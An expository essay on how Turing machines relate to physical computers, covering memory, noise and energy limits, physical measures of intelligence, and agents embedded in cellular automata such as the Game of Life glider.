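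Another difficulty is that a Turing machine has a fixed, finite set of symbols, while almost anything can serve as a "3", including a pattern of stones in the desert or a vapour trail in the sky. Wells suggests that such things may be combinations of a few basic symbols, just as a universal machine can encode another machine's alphabet in its own. But he doesn't say what the basic symbols are, and many physical quantities vary continuously.

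The most serious mismatch is that a symbol on a tape stays the same until the control comes back and changes it, while objects in the world can change at any time. The pedestrian's traffic lights, for example, may turn red while he is looking at a map. Wells admits this difference, but says that theories which put the symbols inside the head have difficulties here too. That defence is weak because a memory, unlike a street, is meant to keep its contents. Wells removes the boundary between the computing machine and its surroundings, but his tape, like Hutter's environment, does nothing until the agent acts.

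## Turing machines and physical computers: memory, noise and energy

A Turing machine never runs out of tape, never misreads a symbol and uses no electricity. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first electronic computers, objected to this kind of model in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. In formal logic, it matters only whether a procedure reaches its result in a finite number of steps. For a real machine, the number of steps also matters, because a late answer may be useless and each step is another chance for a part to fail. Von Neumann called for a logic of automata that would account for the length of a computation and allow each operation a small probability of error.

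The longer a calculation runs, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each step has a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong, a calculation of a thousand steps has a 99.9999% chance of containing no errors. That chance falls to 37% for a billion steps and to about 1 in 22,000 for ten billion.

### Finite memory and the unlimited tape

A computer with 16 GiB of memory holds 2³⁷ bits, or about 137 billion, so the memory has 2^(2³⁷) possible states, a number with about 41 billion digits. Without a disk or a network connection, the computer is a finite-state machine.

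A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states, so its halting problem is decidable in principle. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever, so a program that runs for more steps than there are states must be in a loop. A second, identical computer can detect the loop by running the same program at half the speed. If the two are ever in the same state after the start, the program will never stop. Turing's proof still holds because it rules out a single method for machines of every size, whereas this method needs two computers as large as the one being tested.

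The method is almost useless in practice. A program that counts through every value of a 100-bit number and then stops uses less than a billionth of the memory, but takes about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A finite version of the halting problem also remains. The *space hierarchy theorem* states, roughly, that machines with more memory can solve more problems. It implies that no program with much less than s bits of memory can decide, for every program limited to s bits, whether it halts.

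The unlimited tape is often the better model because programmers rarely design a method for one size of memory. The school method of addition works for numbers of any length, and on a real computer it fails only when the numbers no longer fit in memory. A complete table of the computer's 2^(2³⁷) states would describe that failure exactly, but nobody could find the rule for addition in it. A computer with 32 GiB would also need a different table. A Turing machine for addition takes a few lines to write, applies to both computers and predicts what happens when someone installs more memory.

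The tape also only has to be extendable, not infinite. A machine that stops after T steps has visited at most about T squares, and it may be possible to do the same computation with far fewer. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-generated results, lists a way to simulate T steps of a one-tape Turing machine in memory that grows roughly as T^(2/5). Ignoring constant factors, that is a million symbols for a computation of 10¹⁵ steps.

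A theory built around the limits of one generation of computers would soon be out of date. Genewein and colleagues report in *From AGI to ASI* that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, which compounds to a factor of more than 30 billion.

The defence of the unlimited tape fails when the question depends on how much memory the agent has. AIXI stores its whole history. A robot that records a megabyte of video a second fills 16 GiB in less than five hours and then has to decide what to delete. Deciding well takes intelligence, and a model with an unlimited tape leaves this task out. The defence is also weak for an embedded agent, whose extra memory would have to come from the world it is trying to model. A theorem that an agent will *eventually* behave well may apply only after the agent's history has outgrown any memory that anyone could build.

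A rough test of a conclusion drawn from the Turing machine model is whether it also holds for the real machine and every larger one, except in cases too large for the machine's memory. "This program adds correctly" passes, but "this agent never needs to forget" fails because it is false for any finite memory.

### Storing a tape in a single number

Computers usually need more parts to have more memory, but in theory a single quantity could store an entire tape. The tape 0101 can be written as the binary fraction 0.0101, which is 5/16. Doubling the number moves every digit one place to the left, much as a machine moves along its tape. With perfect precision, the position of one pointer between 0 and 1 could store any number of symbols.

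Some machines calculate with continuous quantities. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) describes Vannevar Bush's differential analyser of 1931, which solved differential equations mechanically. It also classes neural networks as models with continuous states. Mathematicians have found many simple continuous systems that can simulate any Turing machine if nothing disturbs them, and the OpenAI collection adds certain fluid flows to these.

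These systems can be unpredictable in a deeper way than the weather. Forecasters may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday, but they can give a fairly accurate distribution of temperatures for a day next year (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2018, *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*). In a system that imitates a Turing machine, even such long-run statistics may be uncomputable, because they can depend on whether the machine halts.

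A little noise removes this difficulty. If every step shifts the pointer at random by up to a millionth of the scale, the thirtieth binary digit of its position no longer carries information from one step to the next. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas proved that for a broad class of systems, noise makes the long-run statistics computable, even though it makes the next few steps harder to predict.

### The space-bounded Church–Turing thesis

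The *physical Church–Turing thesis* claims that a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a physical device can finish in a finite time. It puts no limit on how much tape the Turing machine may need. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019) propose a stricter version that limits the tape in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*.

They define a system's memory as the most information it can carry from one step to the next:

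```
M   =   max  I(X_t ; X_t+1)   =   max  [ H(X_t+1)  −  H(X_t+1 | X_t) ]
```

X_t is the state at step t. H(X_t+1) measures the uncertainty about the next state, and H(X_t+1 | X_t) measures the uncertainty that remains when the present state is known. The difference, I, is the number of bits of information the present state provides about the next. M is the maximum of I over all probability distributions of the present state. For a reliable computer with N states, M is at most log₂ N, so a 16 GiB memory counts as 2³⁷ bits, its nominal capacity.

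Suppose a pointer moves along a scale from 0 to 1, and noise makes each step end at a random point in an interval one millionth wide. Knowing the pointer's present position narrows its next position from a million such intervals to one, so its memory is at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. If the noise instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶, the figure is about 18 bits.

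Halving the noise adds only one bit. To hold a kilobyte (8,192 bits), a single pointer would need noise of about 10⁻²⁴⁶⁶, far lower than any conceivable instrument could achieve. About 410 pointers with 20 bits each would hold the same amount. A large memory therefore needs many parts rather than extreme precision.

The *space-bounded Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a physical system with memory s can perform only computations in the class SPACE(s^O(1)), even with unlimited time. A Turing machine whose tape is limited to some fixed power of s could perform the same computations. A deterministic machine with 20 bits of memory has 2²⁰ states, about a million, so it either halts within that many steps or never does. By the thesis, a noisy pointer with 20 bits of memory is similarly limited, however long it runs.

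Because their thesis limits memory rather than time, Braverman and colleagues expect it to hold in a quantum world. Quantum computers probably violate the *extended* Church–Turing thesis, which claims that ordinary computers can reproduce any physical computation without a drastic loss of speed. But an ordinary computer can reproduce a quantum computation using at most about the square of the quantum computer's memory, though it may take far longer.

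### What is proved and what is postulated

Braverman, Schneider and Rojas postulate the thesis for physical systems in general, but their proofs cover only particular mathematical models. In these models, a fixed rule updates the state and random noise then perturbs it.

The first theorem extends the earlier result about noise to systems with infinitely many dimensions, provided that the space of possible states is compact, which roughly means bounded and without gaps. Noise blurs similar long-run patterns together, so only finitely many well-separated ones remain, and an exhaustive search can find them all.

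The second theorem adds a limit on memory. It assumes that the noise is Gaussian with size ε, that the system has a fixed number of dimensions, and that the rule governing it is smooth and easy to calculate. A program can then compute the system's long-run probabilities to n binary digits using memory that grows only polynomially in log(1/ε) and log n. For noise of 10⁻⁶ and a thousand digits, these logarithms are about 20 and 10 in base 2.

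A system with this much noise can still compute. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (Braverman, Rojas and Schneider, 2018) shows how to embed a Turing machine with a limited tape in a noisy rule on the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose the machine has 16 configurations, counting every combination of its internal state, head position and tape contents.

1. Divide the interval into 512 equal pieces. Each of the 256 pieces in the lower half stands for one configuration and one step count from 0 to 15.
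2. From any point in a piece, the rule jumps to the centre of the piece that stands for the machine's next configuration and the next step count. Noise then moves the state slightly off centre.
3. If the machine accepts its input, the state passes through all 256 pieces in the upper half and then returns to the start.
4. If the machine rejects its input, or reaches the last step count without an answer, the state returns to the start at once.

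Each piece is about 0.002 wide, so noise of 10⁻⁶ practically never pushes the state into the wrong one, and the next jump removes the small error. The state spends at least a third of its time in the upper half if the machine accepts, and almost none otherwise. Anyone who can calculate the long-run statistics can therefore tell whether it accepts. The construction also shows that the memory limit is close to the best possible, because a program with much less memory could not calculate these statistics for every such machine.

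Digital electronics also copes with noise by returning signals to the centre at every step. A circuit treats any voltage near the one for 0 as a 0 and passes on a clean signal. Von Neumann studied another remedy, copying parts and taking a majority vote. If three copies of a part each fail independently 1% of the time, and the vote itself is reliable, the majority is wrong in about 0.03% of cases. In lectures published in 1956, he showed that such schemes can work even when the voting parts are unreliable, as long as all the parts are reliable enough.

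Noise therefore does not stop a computer whose memory can grow from acting as a universal Turing machine. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas give an ordinary computer with expandable storage as an example of a system that withstands noise. Such a computer has no fixed number of dimensions, because each new memory chip adds more. They conjecture that uncomputable behaviour never survives noise in a system with a fixed, finite number of dimensions. One known system with a fixed number of dimensions does perform universal computation despite noise, but its states extend over an unlimited range, so its memory is infinite by the definition above.

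Extending these theorems to all of physics leaves several gaps. The noise in a real system might be hard to calculate, which could make the system hard to simulate even if it had little memory. A hypothetical system could also fit more and more computation into ever shorter times, but Braverman and colleagues exclude this case by citing the minimum time that quantum mechanics sets for one operation. The thesis also covers only closed systems. An agent with a camera or a notebook can use information stored outside itself, so the limit applies to the agent and its surroundings together.

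### Time and memory after the results of 2026

The argument for the thesis draws on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas cite a well-known chain of classes:

```
LOGSPACE   ⊆   P   ⊆   NP   ⊆   PSPACE
```

LOGSPACE contains problems that a machine can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. P contains those it can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. Finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another is a typical example, since such a group is hard to find but easy to check. PSPACE contains problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes.

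In 2019 researchers believed all four classes were different, but had proved only that the first differs from the last. The most famous of these questions, whether P equals NP, is still open. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 3, 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, that he believes P and NP differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

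In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. No method that uses only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a polynomial number of operations.

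Another widespread belief about computing time, the *exponential-time hypothesis*, turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each on three of the variables. The hypothesis stated that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved in October that an algorithm can reduce the exponent to the order of n log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. Many results about the minimum time needed to solve other problems had assumed the hypothesis.

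Memory limits are better established, because many of them follow from counting states. A 2026 result also settled how much memory a machine can save by making random choices. Hoza's *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation* had described the common conjecture that they save no more than a constant factor, as long as the program always halts. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the proof that L = RL = BPL among the results that OpenAI released in October. L is another name for LOGSPACE, and RL and BPL allow random choices with different kinds of error.

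Before the new theorem, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the best method for removing the coin tosses could raise the memory needed from log n to about (log n)^(3/2), divided by a slowly growing term. The thesis did not depend on the theorem, because it already allowed memory use to be raised to a fixed power. But the theorem strengthens the case for treating memory as a basic resource, since a machine cannot use random choices to make up for a serious lack of memory.

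The same post mentions that any problem a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time is in PSPACE. This agrees with the claim that quantum computing may save much time but little memory.

### The energy cost of forgetting

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Before the erasure, a memory cell may be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one. The underlying laws of physics don't merge different states, so the lost distinction has to pass into the surroundings as heat. The minimum for one bit is

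```
k · T · ln 2   =   1.38 × 10⁻²³  ×  300  ×  0.693   ≈   2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules
```

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins, and 300 kelvins is about room temperature. Suppose that a chip has ten billion switches, and that each erases a bit a billion times a second. Landauer's limit requires only 0.03 watts, whereas a fast processor may use 100 watts or more.

The limit matters for exhaustive search. If AIXItl, Hutter's computable agent, tried all 200-bit programs in one cycle and erased just one bit for each, that cycle would need as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 380,000 years.

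Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a Turing machine can avoid erasure by recording every step, copying out the answer, and then running backwards to clear the record. In principle, such a machine can use as little energy as one likes if it runs slowly enough, but it needs extra memory for the record. Assuming an unlimited tape therefore leaves out the energy needed for erasure as well as the limit on memory, because a machine that never fills its tape never has to erase anything. The robot with the full 16 GiB memory must erase old data to store new data, unless it can compress its recordings. The minimum power needed to erase a megabyte a second is tiny, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts.

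In *Thermodynamic costs of Turing machines* (2020), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert relate heat to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They consider a universal machine designed to waste no energy when its input consists of random bits. When it runs a program of ℓ bits whose output has a complexity of K bits, the heat it gives off is about ℓ − K times Landauer's limit. For a 1,000-bit program whose output has a complexity of 400 bits, the heat is about 600 times the limit.

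This machine can therefore produce any output, however complex, while releasing less than a fixed amount of heat, if it is given the shortest program for that output. But no general method can find the shortest program, and searching for it also takes energy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also proved that the average heat over random programs is infinite, because programs that release very large amounts of heat aren't rare enough to keep the average finite.

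These results help explain why the Heating Up game, in which a box of prizes destroys itself if the agent gives off too much heat, is so hard to represent. If reversing the hash means trying 2⁶⁰ candidates and erasing 256 bits for each, the minimum heat is less than one joule. A real computer would give off far more, by an amount that depends on its circuits, so a tester cannot tell from a complete listing of the agent's program whether the box will survive.

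### Physical measures of intelligence

Some researchers want to include energy in the definition of intelligence. In 2025 Elija Perrier proposed *watts per intelligence*, which compares the power a system uses with a measure of how intelligent it is. If two systems get the same score, one using 20 watts and the other 2,000, the first is a hundred times as efficient. The comparison requires a separate measure of intelligence, so it depends on that measure's choice of tasks and weights.

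Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, goes further and tries to define intelligence in physical terms alone:

```
intelligence   =   work done towards a goal  /  information irreversibly processed
```

Work is measured in joules and information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). To find the work, one compares what happens in the environment with what would have happened if the agent had been passive. An avalanche that was about to start anyway therefore doesn't count as the agent's work, but a large effect that the agent sets off with a small signal does.

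This last feature lets a system score highly on the measure without being intelligent. Suppose a thermostat registers one bit of information (0.69 nats), "cold", and switches on a one-kilowatt heater for ten minutes. If the goal is to warm the room, the thermostat has produced 600,000 joules of useful work, or about 870,000 joules per nat. A chess champion who thinks for ten minutes and then moves a piece scores far lower, because she processes much more information and does almost no work.

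Fagan's formula contains a term that selects the part of the work relevant to the goal, and a tester could define it so that the champion scores higher. But that term would then contain most of the judgement about what counts as intelligent, and it does not come from physics. The formula also rates an agent in one environment, so it measures how efficiently a system does something rather than how many different things it can do. One attractive feature is that Fagan does not assume the agent's boundary, but identifies the agent as the smallest region that maximises efficiency. Orseau and Ring left open where an agent ends.

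Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, uses physical limits to argue that any intelligent agent has to represent the world in discrete symbols. Li's agent has limited memory, computing power and input. According to Li, it can change its picture of the world only if the complexity of the change is at most

```
B   ≈   P · Δt / (k · T · ln 2)
```

where P is the agent's maximum power and Δt is the time available. A continuous and detailed picture would exceed this limit, so the agent needs a compact one made of reusable parts.

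The limit is far too loose to support this conclusion. For a brain that uses 20 watts at body temperature, B is about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so in one second B would allow a change hundreds of millions of times as complex as the whole model. Complexity is also a poor guide to heat. Replacing a trillion random bits with zeros is simple to describe but erases a trillion bits, while a complicated but reversible rearrangement erases none.

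Li has a better argument that does not depend on energy. An agent can learn what an action does only if it meets similar situations more than once. A picture of 100 black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. If an agent saw a billion of them, chosen at random, the probability that any two were identical would be about 4 in 10 trillion. Real images are far from random, but exact repetition is still rare, so the agent has to treat many different images as the same situation. This is a good reason to group observations, but not to think that the groups must form a language or a logic.

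### Whether AI needs Turing machines

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued in *The Irrelevance of Turing Machines to AI* (2002) that AI could do without the Turing machine model. He traced computers back to machines that control physical processes, such as looms, and machines that perform abstract operations, such as calculators. In his view, modern computers combine the two, and engineers could have developed them without Turing's theory.

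Sloman held that AI depends on features of computers other than universality, the ability to compute every computable function given unlimited memory and time. Computers can take on a huge number of different states and switch between them quickly, change their own rules, run several processes at once, respond to interruptions, and monitor what they are doing. Animal brains share many of these features, but universality would matter little to an animal, since a universal brain could still react too slowly to escape a predator.

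Even complexity theorists rarely work with a Turing machine's actual rules. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses a classic proof that relies on a Turing machine being able to combine some strings of bits in polynomial time. Fortnow had left this fact out of an earlier account of the proof because it is so obvious, but proving it in full detail in the proof checker Lean is very complicated.

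However, theorists need an exact model to state what they have proved. The checked version of L = RL = BPL concerns Turing machines with several tapes that receive a fresh coin toss at each step and halt within polynomial time whatever the outcomes of the tosses. A proof checker could not have checked a vaguer statement about "a computer with little memory". Negative results such as the undecidability of the halting problem also need an exact model, because they have to cover every possible program.

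Sloman's argument is convincing about how people build intelligent systems, but it is weaker against the formal definitions. Legg and Hutter use Turing machines to specify which environments count and how much weight each one gets, not to describe how an agent works inside. Formal definitions can also avoid Turing machines. Zimmermann and colleagues use finite-state machines for both agents and environments, but the tester then has to decide how large the machines may be and which to include.

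## Cellular automata as worlds that contain their agents

In a cellular automaton, the same local rule updates every cell, so an agent's memory, its sensors and the things around it are all patterns on one grid. The agent has no place of its own, unlike in Orseau and Ring's model, where a Turing machine has one tape reserved for the agent.

This suits theorists of embedded agents, because several facts about physical agents follow from the rule. Thinking takes time, since an effect spreads by at most one cell per step. In an agent 20 cells wide, an event at the left edge takes at least 19 steps to affect the right edge, and meanwhile the rest of the grid keeps changing. A stray pattern can break the agent, because only other cells protect its cells. The agent also has to change cells to calculate, and some of those cells have neighbours outside it.

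### An agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring sketch an agent of this kind to illustrate their measure, which rates an initial program by its expected utility when the environment itself runs it. The world is the Game of Life. The programmers fill in a square of cells, say 10 by 10, which makes the program 100 bits long. There may be infinitely many cells outside the square, and they may start in any state. A critical part of the square holds a particular pattern, the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 at every step while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise, so the best program is the one whose heart survives longest on average.

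The danger comes from gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Suppose the heart is a *block*, a two-by-two square of live cells. In an empty world a block never changes, because each live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell has more than two. If a glider has a 1% chance of hitting the block at each step, the block lasts 100 steps on average. If the other 96 cells form a shield that stops nine gliders in ten, the block lasts 1,000 steps on average.

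The measure's ρ, the probabilities of what the environment will do, is easier to specify for Life than for our universe. Life's rule is known, so ρ only has to assign probabilities to the starting patterns outside the square.

Orseau and Ring suggest that the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently if the square is large enough. But the Game of Life has small stationary patterns, called eaters, that absorb a glider arriving along a particular line and then return to their original shape. If gliders come along only a few lines, a ring of eaters is enough for survival, and the best agent is a fixed barrier that does not learn. Survival requires intelligence only if the programmers expect dangers too varied for any fixed defence that fits in the square.

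Nothing in the square has to represent the goal. The programmers use the utility function to calculate the best 100 bits, which may contain no description of a heart. The heart may also drift away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring mention another possible utility, the number of live cells in the whole grid. With that goal, the agent would have no definite location after the first step.

### A glider as an agent

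The programmers decide what the survival agent's heart is. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, instead studied a pattern whose survival depends only on the rule of the world. His subject in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) is the glider itself. A glider has five live cells. At each step two of them die and two dead cells come alive, and after four steps the original shape reappears one cell further down and to the right:

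```
 step 0      step 1      step 2      step 3      step 4

. # . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .
. . # .     # . # .     . . # .     . # . .     . . # .
# # # .     . # # .     # . # .     . . # #     . . . #
. . . .     . # . .     . # # .     . # # .     . # # #
```

Beer counts the dead cells next to these five as part of the glider, because the next shape appears only if they are dead. A glider has two shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket, and each can have four orientations and two mirror images, giving 16 possible configurations.

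Another 24 cells surround the glider. Each is alive or dead, so there are 2²⁴ (16,777,216) possible surroundings, and Beer tried all of them on both shapes. The wedge was still a glider after one step in 72,440 cases, and the rocket in 22,496. For either shape, more than 99.5% of surroundings destroy the glider in one step.

The surroundings that a glider survives fall into six classes. Two have no effect on it, one changes the sequence of its shapes but not its heading, two reverse its heading, and one reflects it. An onlooker can distinguish millions of surroundings, but the glider responds in only six ways. Its response also depends on its own state, since surroundings that only change the sequence of a glider in its wedge shape destroy one in its rocket shape. In terms of the interaction loop, the class of surroundings works as an observation, and the glider's next configuration is both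 its new internal state and its action.

Beer takes his vocabulary from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They described a living thing as *autopoietic*, or self-producing, meaning a network of processes that keeps producing the same network. They called the set of interactions such a system can undergo without disintegrating its *cognitive domain*. By their definition, a bacterium has cognition even though it has no nerves. Beer's six classes are the cognitive domain of a glider.

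These results cover a single step, with surroundings that Beer chose freely. In Life, the surroundings must also obey the rule, and the glider changes them as they change it. When Beer placed each of the 72,440 survivable surroundings around a wedge in an otherwise empty grid and let the world run, the glider survived a second step in 4,458 cases, five steps in 2,362 and more than ten in 2,241. After the second step, every surviving glider kept moving undisturbed. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) completed the analysis for sufficiently small Life worlds by combining a graph of how the glider responds to its surroundings with a graph of how they respond to the glider, and deriving every life that a glider can lead there.

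The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that self-production is not enough for an agent to make sense of its world, because it separates survival from destruction but doesn't make one survivable situation better or worse than another. He wanted to add *adaptivity*, an organism's ability to regulate itself in relation to the limits of its survival. Beer replied that different interactions leave a glider in different states, which affect what it can survive next, so its past changes its responses without a separate learning mechanism.

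Beer notes that, seen from inside, a glider has only two states, because it cannot detect its own orientation. It also cannot steer towards the few surroundings it could survive. A glider is a good model of how an agent persists and ends, but it would score close to zero on any measure of general intelligence.

Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), distinguish imposed limits on survival from those that arise from the system's own workings. The heart of Orseau and Ring's agent is an imposed limit. For the glider, Beer and colleagues listed every local process that switches one of its cells on or off or keeps it as it is. They found 352 processes with 5,912 dependencies between them, and derived which surroundings a glider survives from this network alone. Orseau and Ring had left open what counts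 as an agent's death, but for a glider the rule of the world determines this once someone has defined what a glider is.

Orseau and Ring also noted that their framework lets one ask what process produced an agent, whereas the usual framework assumes the agent exists from the start. Gliders form by chance in random patterns, without a programmer. Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, tracked how the density of gliders changes after random starts and explained the changes by how gliders form, persist and break up.

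### A world that is always bigger

The *big world hypothesis* is about agents that, unlike a glider, can learn. It holds that the world is bigger than the agent, so an agent may be unable to learn a final, best policy and should keep adapting. Researchers usually build this idea into an experiment by restricting the agent's memory, computing time or energy. Alex Lewandowski and colleagues object in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that such restrictions can be arbitrary and limit the benefit of making an agent larger. They instead derive the restriction from the fact that the agent is part of its world.

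Lewandowski and colleagues place their agents in a *universal-local environment*. Such an environment can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, and the same rule determines every cell's next state from a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life is one example, which they use only to show that such environments exist. They don't suggest programming an agent in it.

Because the rule is local, one can calculate what will happen in a region from the region and a border around it, which widens with the number of steps. For a 10-by-10 region in Life, predicting one step requires the 44 surrounding cells, and predicting ten steps requires 800.

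An *embedded automaton* consists of three groups of cells in such a world. If x stands for the contents of its input cells and θ for those of its internal cells, two functions give the contents y of its output cells and its next internal state θ′:

```
y    =   π(x; θ)
θ′   =   u(x; θ)
```

In a learning agent, x is the observation, y the action and θ the parameters that change as it learns. The grid's own rule has to compute both functions.

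The familiar interaction loop reappears under one condition:

```
b^k(Θ)  =  X      for some number of steps k
```

Θ is the set of internal cells, b^k(Θ) is the border that can influence them within k steps, and X is the set of input cells. The condition is that everything that can affect the agent's internal state during k steps must pass through its inputs. The world then takes k steps for each step of the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that under this condition, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable environment.

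The condition means that the agent senses through its entire boundary. If Life runs ten steps for each step of a 10-by-10-cell agent, the agent's input is all 800 cells in the ten-cell-wide border around it. A glider that hits the agent is part of an observation, even if it destroys the agent.

The condition also restricts only what flows into the agent. In the proof, the environment's state is the state of the whole grid, including the agent's own cells. An agent can therefore still disturb its surroundings by computing, not only through its outputs, as the heat does in the Heating Up game. Two agents with the same policy but different internal workings can have different effects, so the theorem doesn't restore an environment in which a tester could swap one agent for the other. The theorem also applies to a fixed set of cells, but a glider soon moves off the cells it started on.

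The proof that every such agent has limited capacity applies the finite-state argument about ordinary computers. An agent with a hundred internal cells, each alive or dead, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so while its input stays the same, its behaviour cannot have a period longer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The environment can produce longer periods because it is universal and has no edge. Adding cells to the agent raises its limit but keeps it finite. Lewandowski and colleagues add that an agent's sensors have a minimum size, so it cannot read arbitrarily small parts of the world, and that the world may need many steps to compute one step of the agent.

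The agent has this limit because it is part of the world, so nobody has to impose it. The proof uses an infinite grid, but the conclusion also holds on a finite one. The world is then a finite-state machine too, but an agent that occupies 100 of its 10,000 cells has only 2¹⁰⁰ states, while the world has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal that needs no reward. An agent's *interactivity* over the next T steps is

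```
I_T   =   K(future)  −  K(future | past)
```

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's next T inputs and outputs. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest such program when it also receives the record of everything before.

Suppose the record of an agent's next T steps is 1,000 bits long. If describing that future takes 1,000 bits without the agent's past but only 100 with it, the agent's interactivity is 900 bits. An agent that always does the same thing has an interactivity near 0, because a very short program describes its future with or without the past. An agent that tosses coins also has an interactivity near 0, because the program must list about 1,000 random bits either way. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity measures how well an agent can keep adapting, and they call this a thesis because it is speculative. They also prove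 that the highest interactivity an agent can reach lies, up to a constant, between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity.

A tape loop is a counterexample to the thesis. Suppose an agent stores 1,000 random bits and plays them back forever. Its future is complex but can be copied from a record of its past, so its interactivity is close to 1,000 bits, about as high as its memory allows. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that stops learning does worse, but for these automata they count an agent as having stopped only if its internal state no longer changes. The tape loop's state changes each time it moves to the next bit, so by this definition it is still learning.

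The upper limit also needs care, because its proof treats the whole record of behaviour as generated by the agent, although part of it consists of inputs. If the environment keeps repeating a random string of a million bits, the past inputs predict the future ones, and even an agent with almost no memory has an interactivity of about a million bits. The theorem allows a constant that does not depend on the agent, but here that constant would have to be about a million bits, which makes the limit useless for small agents.

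Nobody can compute K in general, so in practice Lewandowski and colleagues use the agent's prediction errors. They take the agent's predictor of its future inputs and outputs, freeze one copy, and let another keep learning. They define interactivity as the frozen copy's squared errors minus the learning copy's, summed over the coming steps. This version handles the tape loop better, because once a predictor has learned the loop, further learning makes no difference and the score falls to zero. To keep the score up, the agent has to keep doing things that it cannot yet predict but can learn to.

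Their experiments leave out the environment. The agent sees only its own last action, which is a list of 1,000 numbers, and a neural network turns that list into the next action. At each step, the program simulates the next ten actions, compares the errors of the two predictors, adjusts the network to widen the gap between those errors, and then takes one action. The predictor is linear, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the inputs.

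Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of network with up to four layers. ReLU networks set negative values to zero between layers, which lets them represent complicated functions. Deep linear networks skip this step, so their layers together compute only a linear function, apart from a final rescaling. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing waves that slowly changed form. A fixed linear predictor could follow these waves for a short stretch, but only one that kept learning could follow them for longer. Wider linear networks did slightly better, and deeper ones much better.

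The networks ran on an ordinary computer and not inside a grid, so these results concern training methods rather than embedding. They may also be specific to this set-up. Each adjustment is calculated through ten simulated steps of up to four layers each, or up to 40 layers in all, and Lewandowski and colleagues think the resulting instability may partly explain why the ReLU network failed. A linear predictor may also give an advantage to a network whose actions are nearly linear.

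### Worlds without a shared clock

All cells in Life change at the same instant, which no physical grid does exactly. Fatès and Morvan, in *An Experimental Study of Robustness to Asynchronism for Elementary Cellular Automata*, trace the first experiments on this assumption to Ingerson and Buvel in 1984. To find out how much of the interesting behaviour of cellular automata comes from updating all cells together, Ingerson and Buvel tested rows of two-state cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. When they changed the timing of the updates, only some rules behaved very differently.

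Fatès and Morvan tested all 256 rules of this kind, apart from mirror images and similar duplicates, on rings of 50 cells. They gave every cell a fixed chance of updating at each step, from 20% to 100%, and measured how the proportion of live cells changed. Fatès (2014), in *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata*, sorts the responses into four groups. Some rules changed gradually, some jumped as soon as updating was no longer synchronous, some changed abruptly at a lower threshold, and some were irregular. Established classifications of the rules by their synchronous behaviour did not predict which group a rule would belong to.

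Patterns in Life depend heavily on all cells updating at the same time. The blinker, for example, is a row of three live cells that turns into a column and back. When the row becomes a column, the two end cells die and the cells above and below the middle come alive. If cells instead update one at a time in random order, each of these four is equally likely to change first. If an end cell does, the two remaining live cells have one live neighbour each, and both die. The blinker therefore vanishes at least half the time.

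Gliders are just as fragile, because four cells have to change at every step. If each cell has a 99% chance of updating, all four change together 96% of the time, and the chance that a glider moves exactly as it would in ordinary Life for 100 steps is about 2%. A block survives any order of updating, because none of its cells is due to change.

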